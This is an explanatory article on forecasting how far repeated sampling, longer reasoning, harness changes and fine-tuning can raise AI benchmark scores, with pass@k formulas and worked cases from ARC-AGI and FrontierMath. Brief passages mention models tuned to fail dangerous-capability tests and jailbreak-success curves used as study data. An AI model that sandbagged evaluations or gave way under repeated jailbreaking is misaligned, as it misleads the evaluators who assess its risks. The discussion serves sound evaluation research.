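# Forecasting how far sampling and fine-tuning can raise an AI benchmark score

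## What is being forecast, and what can raise a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. The problems may be science questions with four possible answers, bugs to fix in real software, or research mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. A *benchmark score* is the share of these problems that a system gets right under stated rules. Forecasting a score means estimating that share before anyone has run the test.

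Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from an enormous body of text to produce text of their own, in small units called tokens. Training such a model from scratch is slow and expensive, but its performance on the same problems can still change afterwards, depending on how long it may reason, how many attempts it gets, how somebody chooses among those attempts, and what extra training it has had. Much of this variation depends on *inference compute*, the computation a model uses while it answers, as distinct from the computation used to train it. A forecaster therefore has to predict how a model will score with a given amount of computation.

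### One model, several scores

GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, has twelve scores on a single benchmark. The benchmark is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains it, ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses. A *harness* is the software around a model that prompts it, gives it tools, manages its context (the text it can see at one time) and collects its answers. The scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* run from 17.5% to 99.9%. At maximum effort Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it kept only the notes it chose to carry forward, and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations. More reasoning did not always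 help, either: in the Standard harness Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with the effort set to "none". (Strictly, an ARC-AGI-3 score measures how economically a player acts, against a human baseline, and not the share of games solved.)

Newspapers compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* printed the same comparison but pointed out that the two figures came from different harnesses. OpenAI had already shown how much the harness could affect scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the harness retained the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it.

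Benchmarks that do count solved problems depend on their settings too. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by up to 11% for one model and 15% for another. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Anthropic reported 65% for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. Anthropic found that infrastructure errors caused up to 6% of tasks to fail in its runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and that most of these errors had nothing to do with the model's ability.

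A developer's announcement may include two different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. OpenAI claimed in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but Epoch AI, which created the test, measured about 10% the following April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said the o3 announcement had included one score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. He didn't know how OpenAI got the higher score, but guessed that it used extreme compute, tools or a majority vote. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the test settings is a claim about a testing configuration.

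### Public and held-back problems

A *split* is a part of a benchmark's problems, public or held back, used to measure a score. ARC Prize has three splits. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize sends the semi-private tasks to commercial providers when it tests their models, and the providers agree not to retain them. Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks.

Scores on public problems tend to overstate a model's ability. The model may have met the problems during training, or its builders may have tuned their methods on them. The public problems may also happen to be easier. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* says that the first public evaluation set appeared easier than the private one, although the organisers had meant the two to be equally hard. On ARC-AGI-3, however, ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private games than on the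 public ones, so there is no standard correction. Public and private scores are also easy to confuse. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* describes how two researchers announced a 51% score as a leap over the previous record of 34%, although the 51% came from public tasks and the 34% from private ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) therefore counts record scores only on the held-back sets. Only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, though OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to some of the rest.

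### Four ways to raise a score

Training a new base model is the expensive way to raise a benchmark score. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys cheaper ways, including better prompts, tools and harness programs, and finds that any extra training they require typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. With prompts, tools and harness programs held constant, there are four other ways to raise the score.

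The simplest way to raise a score is to draw more samples. A *sample* is one complete attempt by a model at one problem, and *pass@1* is the average chance that a single sample is correct. *Coverage*, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in five, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

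Coverage, however, counts a problem as solved even if only one of ten samples is right, and many tests accept only one answer, so better selection can raise the score. The *selected score* is the score on the answer or answers the system chooses to submit from its samples. The system may choose the most frequent answer or use a *verifier*, a program or model that judges whether a sample is correct. In one case that Davidson and colleagues analysed, a verifier rated 100 candidate solutions to each mathematics problem and the system submitted the one with the highest rating. They estimated that matching the gain through training alone would have taken more than 26 times the training compute.

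Longer reasoning puts the extra computation into one attempt instead of many. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, at its "High" setting and 90.4% at "Max", according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On the older ARC-AGI-1, it scored 97.5% at both settings.

Further training changes the model itself. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on examples chosen for a task. In *reinforcement learning*, a human or automatic grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Test-time training* updates the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) on the worked examples that come with a test problem, before the model answers. Ekin Akyürek and a team at MIT tried this on ARC puzzles in 2024, and ARC Prize credits the method with a sixfold improvement in accuracy over models given only ordinary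 fine-tuning.

All four are limited by a *ceiling*, the highest score attainable when some problems are faulty or beyond the model's reach. Faulty problems can be common. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems.

### Fixed-model and dated forecasts

A *fixed-model forecast* predicts the score that one existing model can reach under a given budget. A *dated forecast* predicts the best score that any system will have reached by a given date.

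Evaluators need the fixed-model kind of forecast. A laboratory or government institute that checks a model for dangerous abilities has a limited budget, and the people who later use or steal the model may spend much more. METR (2024), a nonprofit that runs such checks, wrote guidelines for estimating what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of it first. Its reasons are that somebody may fine-tune a released or stolen model, that nobody can put a firm upper limit on what prompting and tools will achieve, and that a developer might have adjusted a model to fail the particular test. In a companion report, METR (2024) proposed adding a safety margin to the measured ability. One developer's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for evaluators to extrapolate from their own effort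 to what potential attackers could achieve with greater resources.

It is unclear how wide the margin should be. Eli and Joel tried to estimate how such gains accumulate over time, as part of risk-assessment work for SaferAI, but concluded that the data were insufficient. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder problems and solve them more reliably. The margin may therefore need to grow, because a test at one small budget may understate each generation by more than the last.

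A dated forecast also depends on whether a better model will appear and whether anyone will run it on the benchmark. In late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 held the ARC-AGI-3 record with 30.2%. By early September, Astra had doubled that score in the Standard harness, and studying Opus 5 and its budget could not have revealed this. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 only at the High setting because it lacked time, so there was no official score for Max. A tester's published rules are also an unreliable guide to what it will pay for. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but the listed Astra runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

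A forecaster can estimate these uncertainties one at a time. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a new generation of models arrives by the date, a 70% chance that someone then runs one under the required rules, and a 60% chance that it passes the threshold once run. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%.

### Stating the question

Imagine a benchmark of 200 mathematics problems, 50 public and 150 held back, on which a certain Model M scores 52% with one attempt at each problem. "Will Model M reach 70%?" has no definite answer. M might manage it on the public problems and fall short on the others, or manage it with ten submissions per problem and fall short with one. A question that somebody could settle would read:

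> What share of the 150 held-back problems will the 1 October 2026 version of Model M answer correctly in a test that the benchmark's owner completes and publishes by 31 December 2026? The model may use up to 1 million tokens per problem across all its attempts. It may run Python code but not search the web. It may submit one answer per problem, without learning whether that answer is right.

That fixes the split, the budget, the tools, the number of submissions and the date. The budget has to cover discarded attempts, or M could draw a thousand samples and count only one. It also needs a definition of which tokens count. Epoch AI's limit on FrontierMath is 1 million tokens, including both those a model reads and those it writes. The rule on submissions may matter most. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly and counted a run as successful if any submission was right. Compared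 with scoring only the first submission, this added 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they did not.

To turn the question into a dated one, replace Model M with "the best-scoring system" and leave the other conditions as they stand.

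### Base rates, distributions and calibration

A *base rate* is how often, or by how much, something happened in comparable past cases, and it is the usual place to begin. McFadyen and colleagues supply a small one. They gave six models far more tokens than usual on some benchmarks and moderately more on others, with these average gains:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
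|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Two in five of the benchmarks gained more than ten points, but not all the results are comparable with a tenfold budget increase for Model M. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are weak evidence because their budgets less than doubled. FrontierMath is the natural comparison because it tests mathematics, but the researchers used only 12 of its problems, so each one is worth more than eight points. On HealthBench, the budget grew six-hundredfold and the score barely rose. All these gains also count a run as correct if any of its submissions was correct, which is more generous than the question about Model M allows.

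Evidence this thin doesn't justify forecasting a single number. A *probability distribution* spreads the forecaster's belief over all the possible scores. For Model M, the median might be 61%, with a one-in-ten chance of a score below 54% and the same chance of one above 72%. An evaluator worried about a score above 70% can see that the chance is a little over one in ten.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur, and about four in five outcomes fall inside the forecaster's 80% ranges, such as the one from 54% to 72%. A single result seldom proves a forecaster wrong, but one far outside the stated range is strong evidence against the forecaster, as happened with a 2021 forecast for the MATH benchmark of competition problems. METR wants evaluators to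 check their projections later against what models turn out to do. Good calibration is not enough, because a forecaster who gives the base rate every time may be perfectly calibrated and still provide no information about Model M in particular.

### Comparing gains on the log-odds scale

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing gains. Davidson and colleagues observed that a 5% improvement on one benchmark may reflect a greater gain in capability than 5% on another, which is why they converted gains into training compute. The difficulty arises within a single benchmark as well, because the room for improvement shrinks as the score rises. A common remedy is to work in *log-odds*:

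log-odds(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the score as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. The quantity in brackets is the odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one.

| Score | Right answers per wrong answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 96% | 24 | 3.18 |

A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds of a correct answer, and a rise from 90% to 96% adds 0.98, more than twice as much for fewer percentage points. The second increase is larger because it removes three-fifths of the errors, while the first removes a fifth.

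The scale also lets a forecaster use a gain measured at one starting score to estimate the gain at another. If a method lifts a model from 50% to 60%, it multiplies the odds by 1.5. At 90%, the same factor raises the odds from 9 to 13.5, which is a score of 93.1%, whereas adding ten points would give an implausible 100%. This estimate assumes that the method has the same effect everywhere on the scale, which a forecaster should test against past cases where there are any.

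The log-odds scale becomes misleading near the top. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 41 held-back problems. Going from 20 right to 21 adds 0.10 in log-odds, going from 39 to 40 adds 0.72, and a perfect score has no finite log-odds. Faulty problems also distort the scale. If 3% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, the ceiling is 97% and a model at 96% can gain at most one more point. To allow for this, we can replace 1 − p with c − p in the log-odds formula, where c is the ceiling. The rise from 90% to 96% then adds 2.01 instead of 0.98.

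## Drawing many samples

A short formula describes how coverage grows as a model draws more samples, but the formula depends on the model's chance of success on each problem, which nobody can observe directly.

### The formula and its estimator

If a model solves a problem with probability p in one sample, k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a benchmark of N problems, coverage is the average of these chances:

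coverage(k) = (1/N) × Σ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k ]

Here pᵢ is the chance of solving problem i in one sample, and the sum runs over all N problems. At k = 1 the formula reduces to pass@1.

An evaluator has to estimate this from a limited number of samples. Drawing exactly k samples per problem and counting the problems with a success works, but for small k the result varies a good deal from one draw to the next. Another option is to draw n samples, find that c of them are correct, and put c/n in the formula in place of p. On average that gives too low an answer. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found a better way in 2021, in their paper on the programming model Codex. For a single problem their estimator, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) restates, is:

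pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a model gets 3 of 16 samples right and we want its pass@4. There are C(16, 4) = 1,820 ways to choose four of the samples, and C(13, 4) = 715 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 715/1,820, or 61%. (Substituting 3/16 for p in 1 − (1 − p)⁴ would give 56%.) The estimator is unbiased because any particular four samples all fail with probability (1 − p)⁴, and averaging over 1,820 such sets doesn't change the expected value.

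The argument requires independent samples. *Beyond Pass@k* criticises evaluators who use the number of test cases in a single submission as n, the number of samples, because ten tests of one program still count as one sample. The estimator also requires n to be at least as large as k. With 16 samples per problem, an evaluator can estimate coverage at up to 16 samples but must extrapolate to 1,000.

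### A benchmark with three kinds of problem

An invented benchmark shows how extrapolation goes wrong. The model's chance of solving a problem is 0.5 per sample for half the problems, 0.01 for another 30%, and zero for the remaining 20%. The middle column below gives the coverage calculated from the formula. The right-hand column gives the coverage if every problem had the benchmark's average success rate of 25.3%.

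| Samples per problem | Coverage | Coverage if all problems were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 53% | 95% |
| 100 | 69% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 100% |

Ten samples are enough to solve nearly all the easy problems. After that, coverage rises only as the model solves problems on which it rarely succeeds, and it never passes 80%. Applying the formula to the 25% score as if it described a single problem would overestimate coverage at ten samples by 42 points. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that when problems differ in difficulty, the curve for the average success rate is always an upper bound on coverage.

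Suppose the benchmark has 200 problems and an evaluator draws 16 samples for each. A long shot fails all 16 times with probability 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, so about 51 of the 60 long shots will show no success, just like the 40 impossible problems. The evaluator therefore sees around 109 problems with at least one success and 91 with none. With more samples, coverage could never exceed 54.5% if all 91 were impossible, but would eventually reach 100% if none were. The results don't show that the true limit is 80%.

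Even small changes to the hidden probabilities can matter. If the impossible problems instead had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per sample, the expected results of 16 samples would hardly change, because about 39 of the 40 problems would still have no successes. But coverage at 1,000 samples would rise from 80% to 93%.

### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran the largest public experiment of this kind in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on four benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school math word problems), MATH (harder math word problems), MiniF2F-MATH (proofs that a computer program can check) and CodeContests (competitive programming problems). They also made up to 250 attempts per bug on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. The models were small or medium-sized and had public weights, ranging from 70 million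 to 70 billion parameters in the mathematics and competitive programming experiments.

| Model and benchmark | Coverage with fewer samples | Coverage with more samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% (1 sample) | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 0.02% (1 sample) | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 0.27% (1 sample) | 57% (10,000 samples) |
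| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 82.9% (100 samples) | 98.4% (10,000 samples) |
| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 0% (1 sample) | 0% (10,000 samples) |

On SWE-bench Lite, the best system of the time solved 43% of the bugs with one attempt each. DeepSeek's much weaker model solved 15.9% with one attempt each, but with 250 attempts per bug it solved 56% at least once. The bugs varied widely in how hard they were for the model. If it had had a 15.9% chance of solving each bug on every attempt, 25 attempts would have brought coverage to about 99%.

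Repeated sampling from a cheaper model could also solve more problems for less money than one attempt with a more expensive model. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39 and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. At equal computation, whether a smaller model did better depended on the benchmark. Llama-3-8B-Instruct always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter version on MATH, GSM8K and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests.

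All these figures measure coverage, and on MATH the system would still have to choose which of its 10,000 answers to submit. On SWE-bench Lite, the system can identify the correct fix by running the software's own tests, so its final score equals its coverage.

Brown and colleagues looked for a formula that would fit the curves and settled on this one:

ln(coverage) ≈ a × k^b

The researchers fitted a and b, which are both negative, separately for each model and benchmark. When coverage is close to 100%, −ln(coverage) is nearly equal to the failure rate, the share of problems with no success in k samples. Under the formula, the failure rate therefore eventually falls as a *power law*, so each doubling of the samples multiplies it by the same factor. The fit was good for most models and tasks but visibly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH. The researchers call these laws less exact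 than the ones that relate a model's performance to its training compute.

"Large Language Monkeys" also found that models from one family trace S-shaped curves with the same slope on a given benchmark when the share of problems solved is plotted against the number of samples on a logarithmic scale. The curves differ only by a sideways shift. A forecaster might therefore be able to approximate a large model's curve with less compute by measuring the whole curve on a small model and shifting it to fit a few measurements from the large one. This would not work where the small model scores zero at every number of samples, as Pythia did on CodeContests.

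### Where the power law comes from

The coverage formula seems to imply that the failure rate falls exponentially rather than as a power law. On any single problem, the failure rate after k samples is (1 − p)^k, so a fixed number of extra samples halves it, however low it already is. At p = 0.5, that number is one. Under a power law, each halving requires multiplying the number of samples by a fixed factor, so each takes more extra samples than the last.

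After k samples, a model has probably solved the problems whose per-sample success rate p is well above 1/k and probably not those whose p is well below it. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. How fast it falls as k grows depends on the mix of difficulties, that is, on how many problems have p below 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on.

If problems' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k samples fail is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 samples, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Each problem's failure rate falls exponentially, but the average falls only about tenfold for every tenfold increase in samples. It falls more slowly if more of the problems have success probabilities near zero.

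Statisticians often describe such a spread with a *Beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, α and β. The smaller α is, the more problems lie near p = 0. After many samples, the failure rate falls in proportion to k^−α. *When More Sampling Hurts* shows that halving the failure rate then takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples, which is twice as many when α = 1.

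Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted a Beta distribution to the curves published by Brown and colleagues. The exponent was typically about 0.35, so each halving of the failure rate requires about seven times as many samples. His formula also has a factor for the model's maximum coverage. In the invented benchmark, that factor would be 0.8, and more sampling would shrink only the gap between coverage and 80%.

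Levi then tried a different explanation. He assumed that successive attempts resemble each other, so each one adds less than an independent attempt would. For example, if attempt number i counts as 1/√i of an independent one, 100 attempts are worth fewer than 19. This version also fitted the published curves well when the number of attempts was large, so a good fit is weak evidence about why coverage grows slowly. The reason matters to a forecaster because prompts that make the attempts more varied might speed up that growth if the attempts are too similar, but would help less if the problems are simply hard.

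*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined individual problems, using the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and attempts to *jailbreak* leading AI systems (to trick them into producing something they should refuse) with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with more attempts, as the formula requires. The averages mostly followed power laws, and the success probabilities included the many very small values needed to produce them. The paper also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b for large k if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1).

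Jailbreaking attempts on Llama 3 8B were an exception that fits this explanation. Their failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every request had succeeded at least once within the sampling budget, so there was no large group of requests with almost no chance of success to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

### Forecasting from a small budget

If the spread of success probabilities determines the curve, a forecaster should estimate the spread and calculate coverage from it. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with a distribution closely related to the Beta. On artificial data, their estimates of the power law's exponent had about a tenth of the relative error of estimates from a line fitted to the coverage curve, which they equate to 100 to 10,000 times less sampling. However, they generated the data from exact power laws, so the test shows how well the method recovers a power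 law that exists, but not whether a given benchmark follows one.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why fitting a line does badly. Forecasters usually plot coverage at 1, 2, 3 and more samples on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line to the points. But the points all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some points are much noisier than others. A power law may also hold only when the number of samples, k, is large, where the forecaster has no data. For example, if the failure rate is 0.6/k + 0.06/k^0.2, the first term is ten times the second at one sample but only a quarter of it at 100. A line fitted to the first few points would mostly follow the first term, even though the second accounts for most of the failure rate at large k.

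Their own method has four steps:

1. For each problem, record the number of samples and the number of successes.
2. Assume that the problems' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution. Any choice of α and β then implies a probability for each count of successes, known as the *Beta-Binomial* distribution.
3. Find the α and β that make the recorded counts most probable.
4. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over that Beta distribution to forecast coverage at k samples.

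The method accepts different numbers of samples for different problems, so more samples can go to the problems where they are most informative. Knowing whether p is 0.25 or 0.75 barely helps predict coverage at 1,000 samples, since the model will solve the problem either way. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new sample to whichever of the hardest problems has had the fewest attempts.

They made forecasts from budgets of 1 to 100 samples per problem and tested them against 10,000 samples per problem that the methods had not seen. Their own forecasts were at least as good as the alternatives for every model, budget and value of k they tried. With the real data, they could not isolate how much of this came from the way they allocated samples. In simulations with many easy problems and a few very hard ones, allocation helped a great deal. It would help less on the invented 200-problem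 benchmark, where half the problems are hard. Even perfect allocation would give the hard problems only 32 samples each instead of 16, and nearly three-quarters of the long shots would still show no success.

For short extrapolations the Beta-Binomial method seems dependable. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applied it to 16 models that had each attempted a set of coding problems five times. From two of the five runs, it predicted how many problems would need no retry over all five with an average error of 2.3 percentage points, and from three runs with an error of 1.5. (The test was a lenient one, because the runs used for the forecast were among the five it had to predict.)

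Longer extrapolations rely on the shape of the Beta distribution, which cannot include a group of impossible problems, so its forecast always approaches 100% as the number of samples grows. The Beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the invented benchmark gives 68% coverage at 10 samples, 90% at 100 and 97% at 1,000, while the true figures are 53%, 69% and 80%. Fitting α and β to the counts would give somewhat different values, but the curve would have the same limit. Adding a factor for maximum coverage, as in Levi's formula, solves this only if the forecaster knows the maximum.

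The method also assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues exclude systems that read their failed attempts or error messages before trying again, because the chance of success then changes from one attempt to the next.

### What sixteen samples cannot determine

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that, in general, neither a better choice of distribution nor a larger benchmark would make long extrapolation safe.

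To illustrate their argument, suppose a model gets half the problems right with one sample per problem. It may have a 50% chance on every problem, or it may always solve one half and never the other. Both cases produce the same results on average, and adding more problems would not distinguish them. Yet with two samples per problem, coverage is 75% in the first case and 50% in the second.

The same thing happens at any number of samples. The results of n samples per problem determine the average of p across the benchmark, the average of p², and so on up to the average of pⁿ. Coverage at k depends on these averages up to that of p^k. When k is greater than n, different spreads of difficulty can have the same first n averages but give different coverage, unless those averages happen to allow only one spread. Singh and Singh construct two spreads that would give identical results at 64 samples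 per problem, although the failure rate follows a power law in one and eventually falls exponentially in the other. Adding problems makes the measured averages more precise, but measuring the higher ones requires more samples per problem.

How much this matters in practice depends on the benchmark. Singh and Singh took the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues released and asked what an evaluator with only 16 samples per problem could have concluded about the failure rate at 1,000 samples. The ranges below contain every value compatible with the 16-sample results.

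| Model and benchmark | Failure rate at 1,000 samples | Range compatible with 16 samples | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 1.5 |

The ratios in the last column can mislead someone forecasting a benchmark score, because a large ratio can correspond to a small difference in coverage. The factor of 2,612 corresponds to coverage between 92.4% and almost 100%, a spread of under 8 points. The factor of 1.5 on CodeContests corresponds to coverage between 22.5% and 49.7%, a spread of 27 points, so the CodeContests score is harder to forecast. The ratio matters more to a company that wants to know how often its model will resist a thousand jailbreak attempts, because the company is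 estimating the share of cases where every attempt fails.

With 64 samples per problem, the ranges shrank to between 6.6% and 6.8% for the smaller model on MATH and to almost a single value on GSM8K and CodeContests. Singh and Singh had removed the ordinary noise of a finite benchmark by calculating as if there were endlessly many problems of the same kinds, so these narrow ranges don't show that 64 samples are generally enough. Their deliberately cautious 95% range, which allows for having only a hundred or so problems, typically ran from almost zero to 42% for the smaller model on MATH with 16 samples.

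They then checked the Beta-Binomial forecast by fitting it to 64 samples per problem, with the same noise removed. For the smaller model on MATH, it forecast a failure rate of 8.7% at 1,000 samples, where the best estimate from the full data was 6.6%. For the larger model, it forecast 4.3% against 3.0% on MATH and 72.3% against 68.1% on CodeContests. These errors of one to about four points of coverage are tolerable for most purposes. On GSM8K it forecast a failure rate of 0.001% against 0.21%, which is an error of a fifth of a point in the score but a factor of about 200 in the failure rate. Nearly all the failures there came from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, while it solved every other problem more than a fifth of the time. A smooth curve could not have predicted that outlier from the easy problems.

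The CodeContests figures also show that the failure rate remains somewhat uncertain even with 10,000 samples. The model never solved 87 of the 140 problems. If we assume its chance of solving them is exactly zero, the failure rate at 1,000 samples is 71.3%. If we instead credit each problem with half a success, a standard correction for small counts, the rate is 67.8%. The 3.5-point difference comes entirely from the assumption about the unsolved problems.

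### GPT-5 on FrontierMath

In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025), Epoch AI tried to find out how much of its own FrontierMath benchmark the models of the day could solve with unlimited attempts. It used the 290 private problems in the original edition of Tiers 1–3, the benchmark's main part, and excluded Tier 4, a separate set of harder problems. Lucky guesses were not a concern because the answers are usually large integers or complicated expressions.

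Some earlier results suggested that coverage grows logarithmically with the number of attempts, so each doubling adds the same number of points. If that held, enough attempts would solve the whole benchmark. Epoch ran GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, 32 times at its medium reasoning setting, with ten times the usual token budget.

| Runs of GPT-5 | Problems solved at least once | Coverage | Gain from the last doubling (points) |
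|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

The gains shrank by about one point with each doubling. Epoch AI extended this pattern, expected another half a point from 64 runs and nothing afterwards, and guessed that GPT-5 would stay below 50% however many times it was run. Subtracting a point each time is a crude rule. Under a power law with a ceiling, the gains would instead shrink by a constant factor, which averages about 0.73 in this table. Extending the gains that way adds four more points, for a limit of about 50%, so the two methods nearly agree. Neither method rules out a curve that keeps rising very slowly forever, as Epoch acknowledged.

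Epoch also picked ten problems at random from those that no run of any model had solved, and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. This is good evidence that few of the unsolved problems have a success chance of a few per cent, but weak evidence against smaller chances. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Each attempt would have about a one in a thousand chance of success, and the model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once. If all ten problems had been like that, these 1,000 attempts would still have produced no solutions about 38% of the time.

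To see what other models could add, Epoch AI pooled all 127 of its runs. These included 32 of GPT-5, 16 of ChatGPT Agent (an OpenAI system that could search the web), and 79 of other models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, at least once. The models mostly solved the same problems. GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other model did, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, which Epoch attributed to its web search.

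Epoch called its estimate of the overall limit "guesswork territory". It started from 57%, added seven points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and added six more for further runs of all other models, assuming that these would gain as much as ChatGPT Agent. It also assumed that none of these gains would overlap, so its total of 70% was generous. Epoch then supposed that 10% of the problems were faulty and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably beyond the models of the time.

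### The corrected problems and the newer models

That guess was much too low. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected edition followed in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch repaired 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed 5, together 43% of the original 300. In Tier 4, it repaired 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

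Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the new edition, though the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts. The table lists the parts and editions separately because comparing scores across them would not separate the effect of better models from the effect of different problems.

| Part of FrontierMath | Original edition, October 2025 | Corrected edition, 2026 |
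|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 29% best single run; 57% solved in any run | 87% (Claude Fable 5, June) |
| Tier 4 | 13% best single run; 19% solved in any run | 88% (Claude Fable 5, June); 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |

The October figures for Tier 4 come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, where GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 private problems in one run and eight across two runs. OpenAI, the model's developer, reported the 98% figure itself in *GPT-6 Astra*.

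Epoch's limit of 70% applied only to models that existed in October 2025, so Claude Fable 5's later score of 87% on Tiers 1–3 does not refute it. In the same article, Epoch repeated its projection that a model would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. It called this believable, partly because further training might make models reliable on the 57% of problems they had already solved once.

Reliability alone cannot account for the 87% score. On the 285 private problems of the corrected edition, that score is about 248 right answers, and the pooled runs had solved only 165 problems. Claude Fable 5 must therefore have solved at least 83 that no earlier run had. It may have solved some of these through greater ability, while others may have become solvable only when Epoch corrected the answer.

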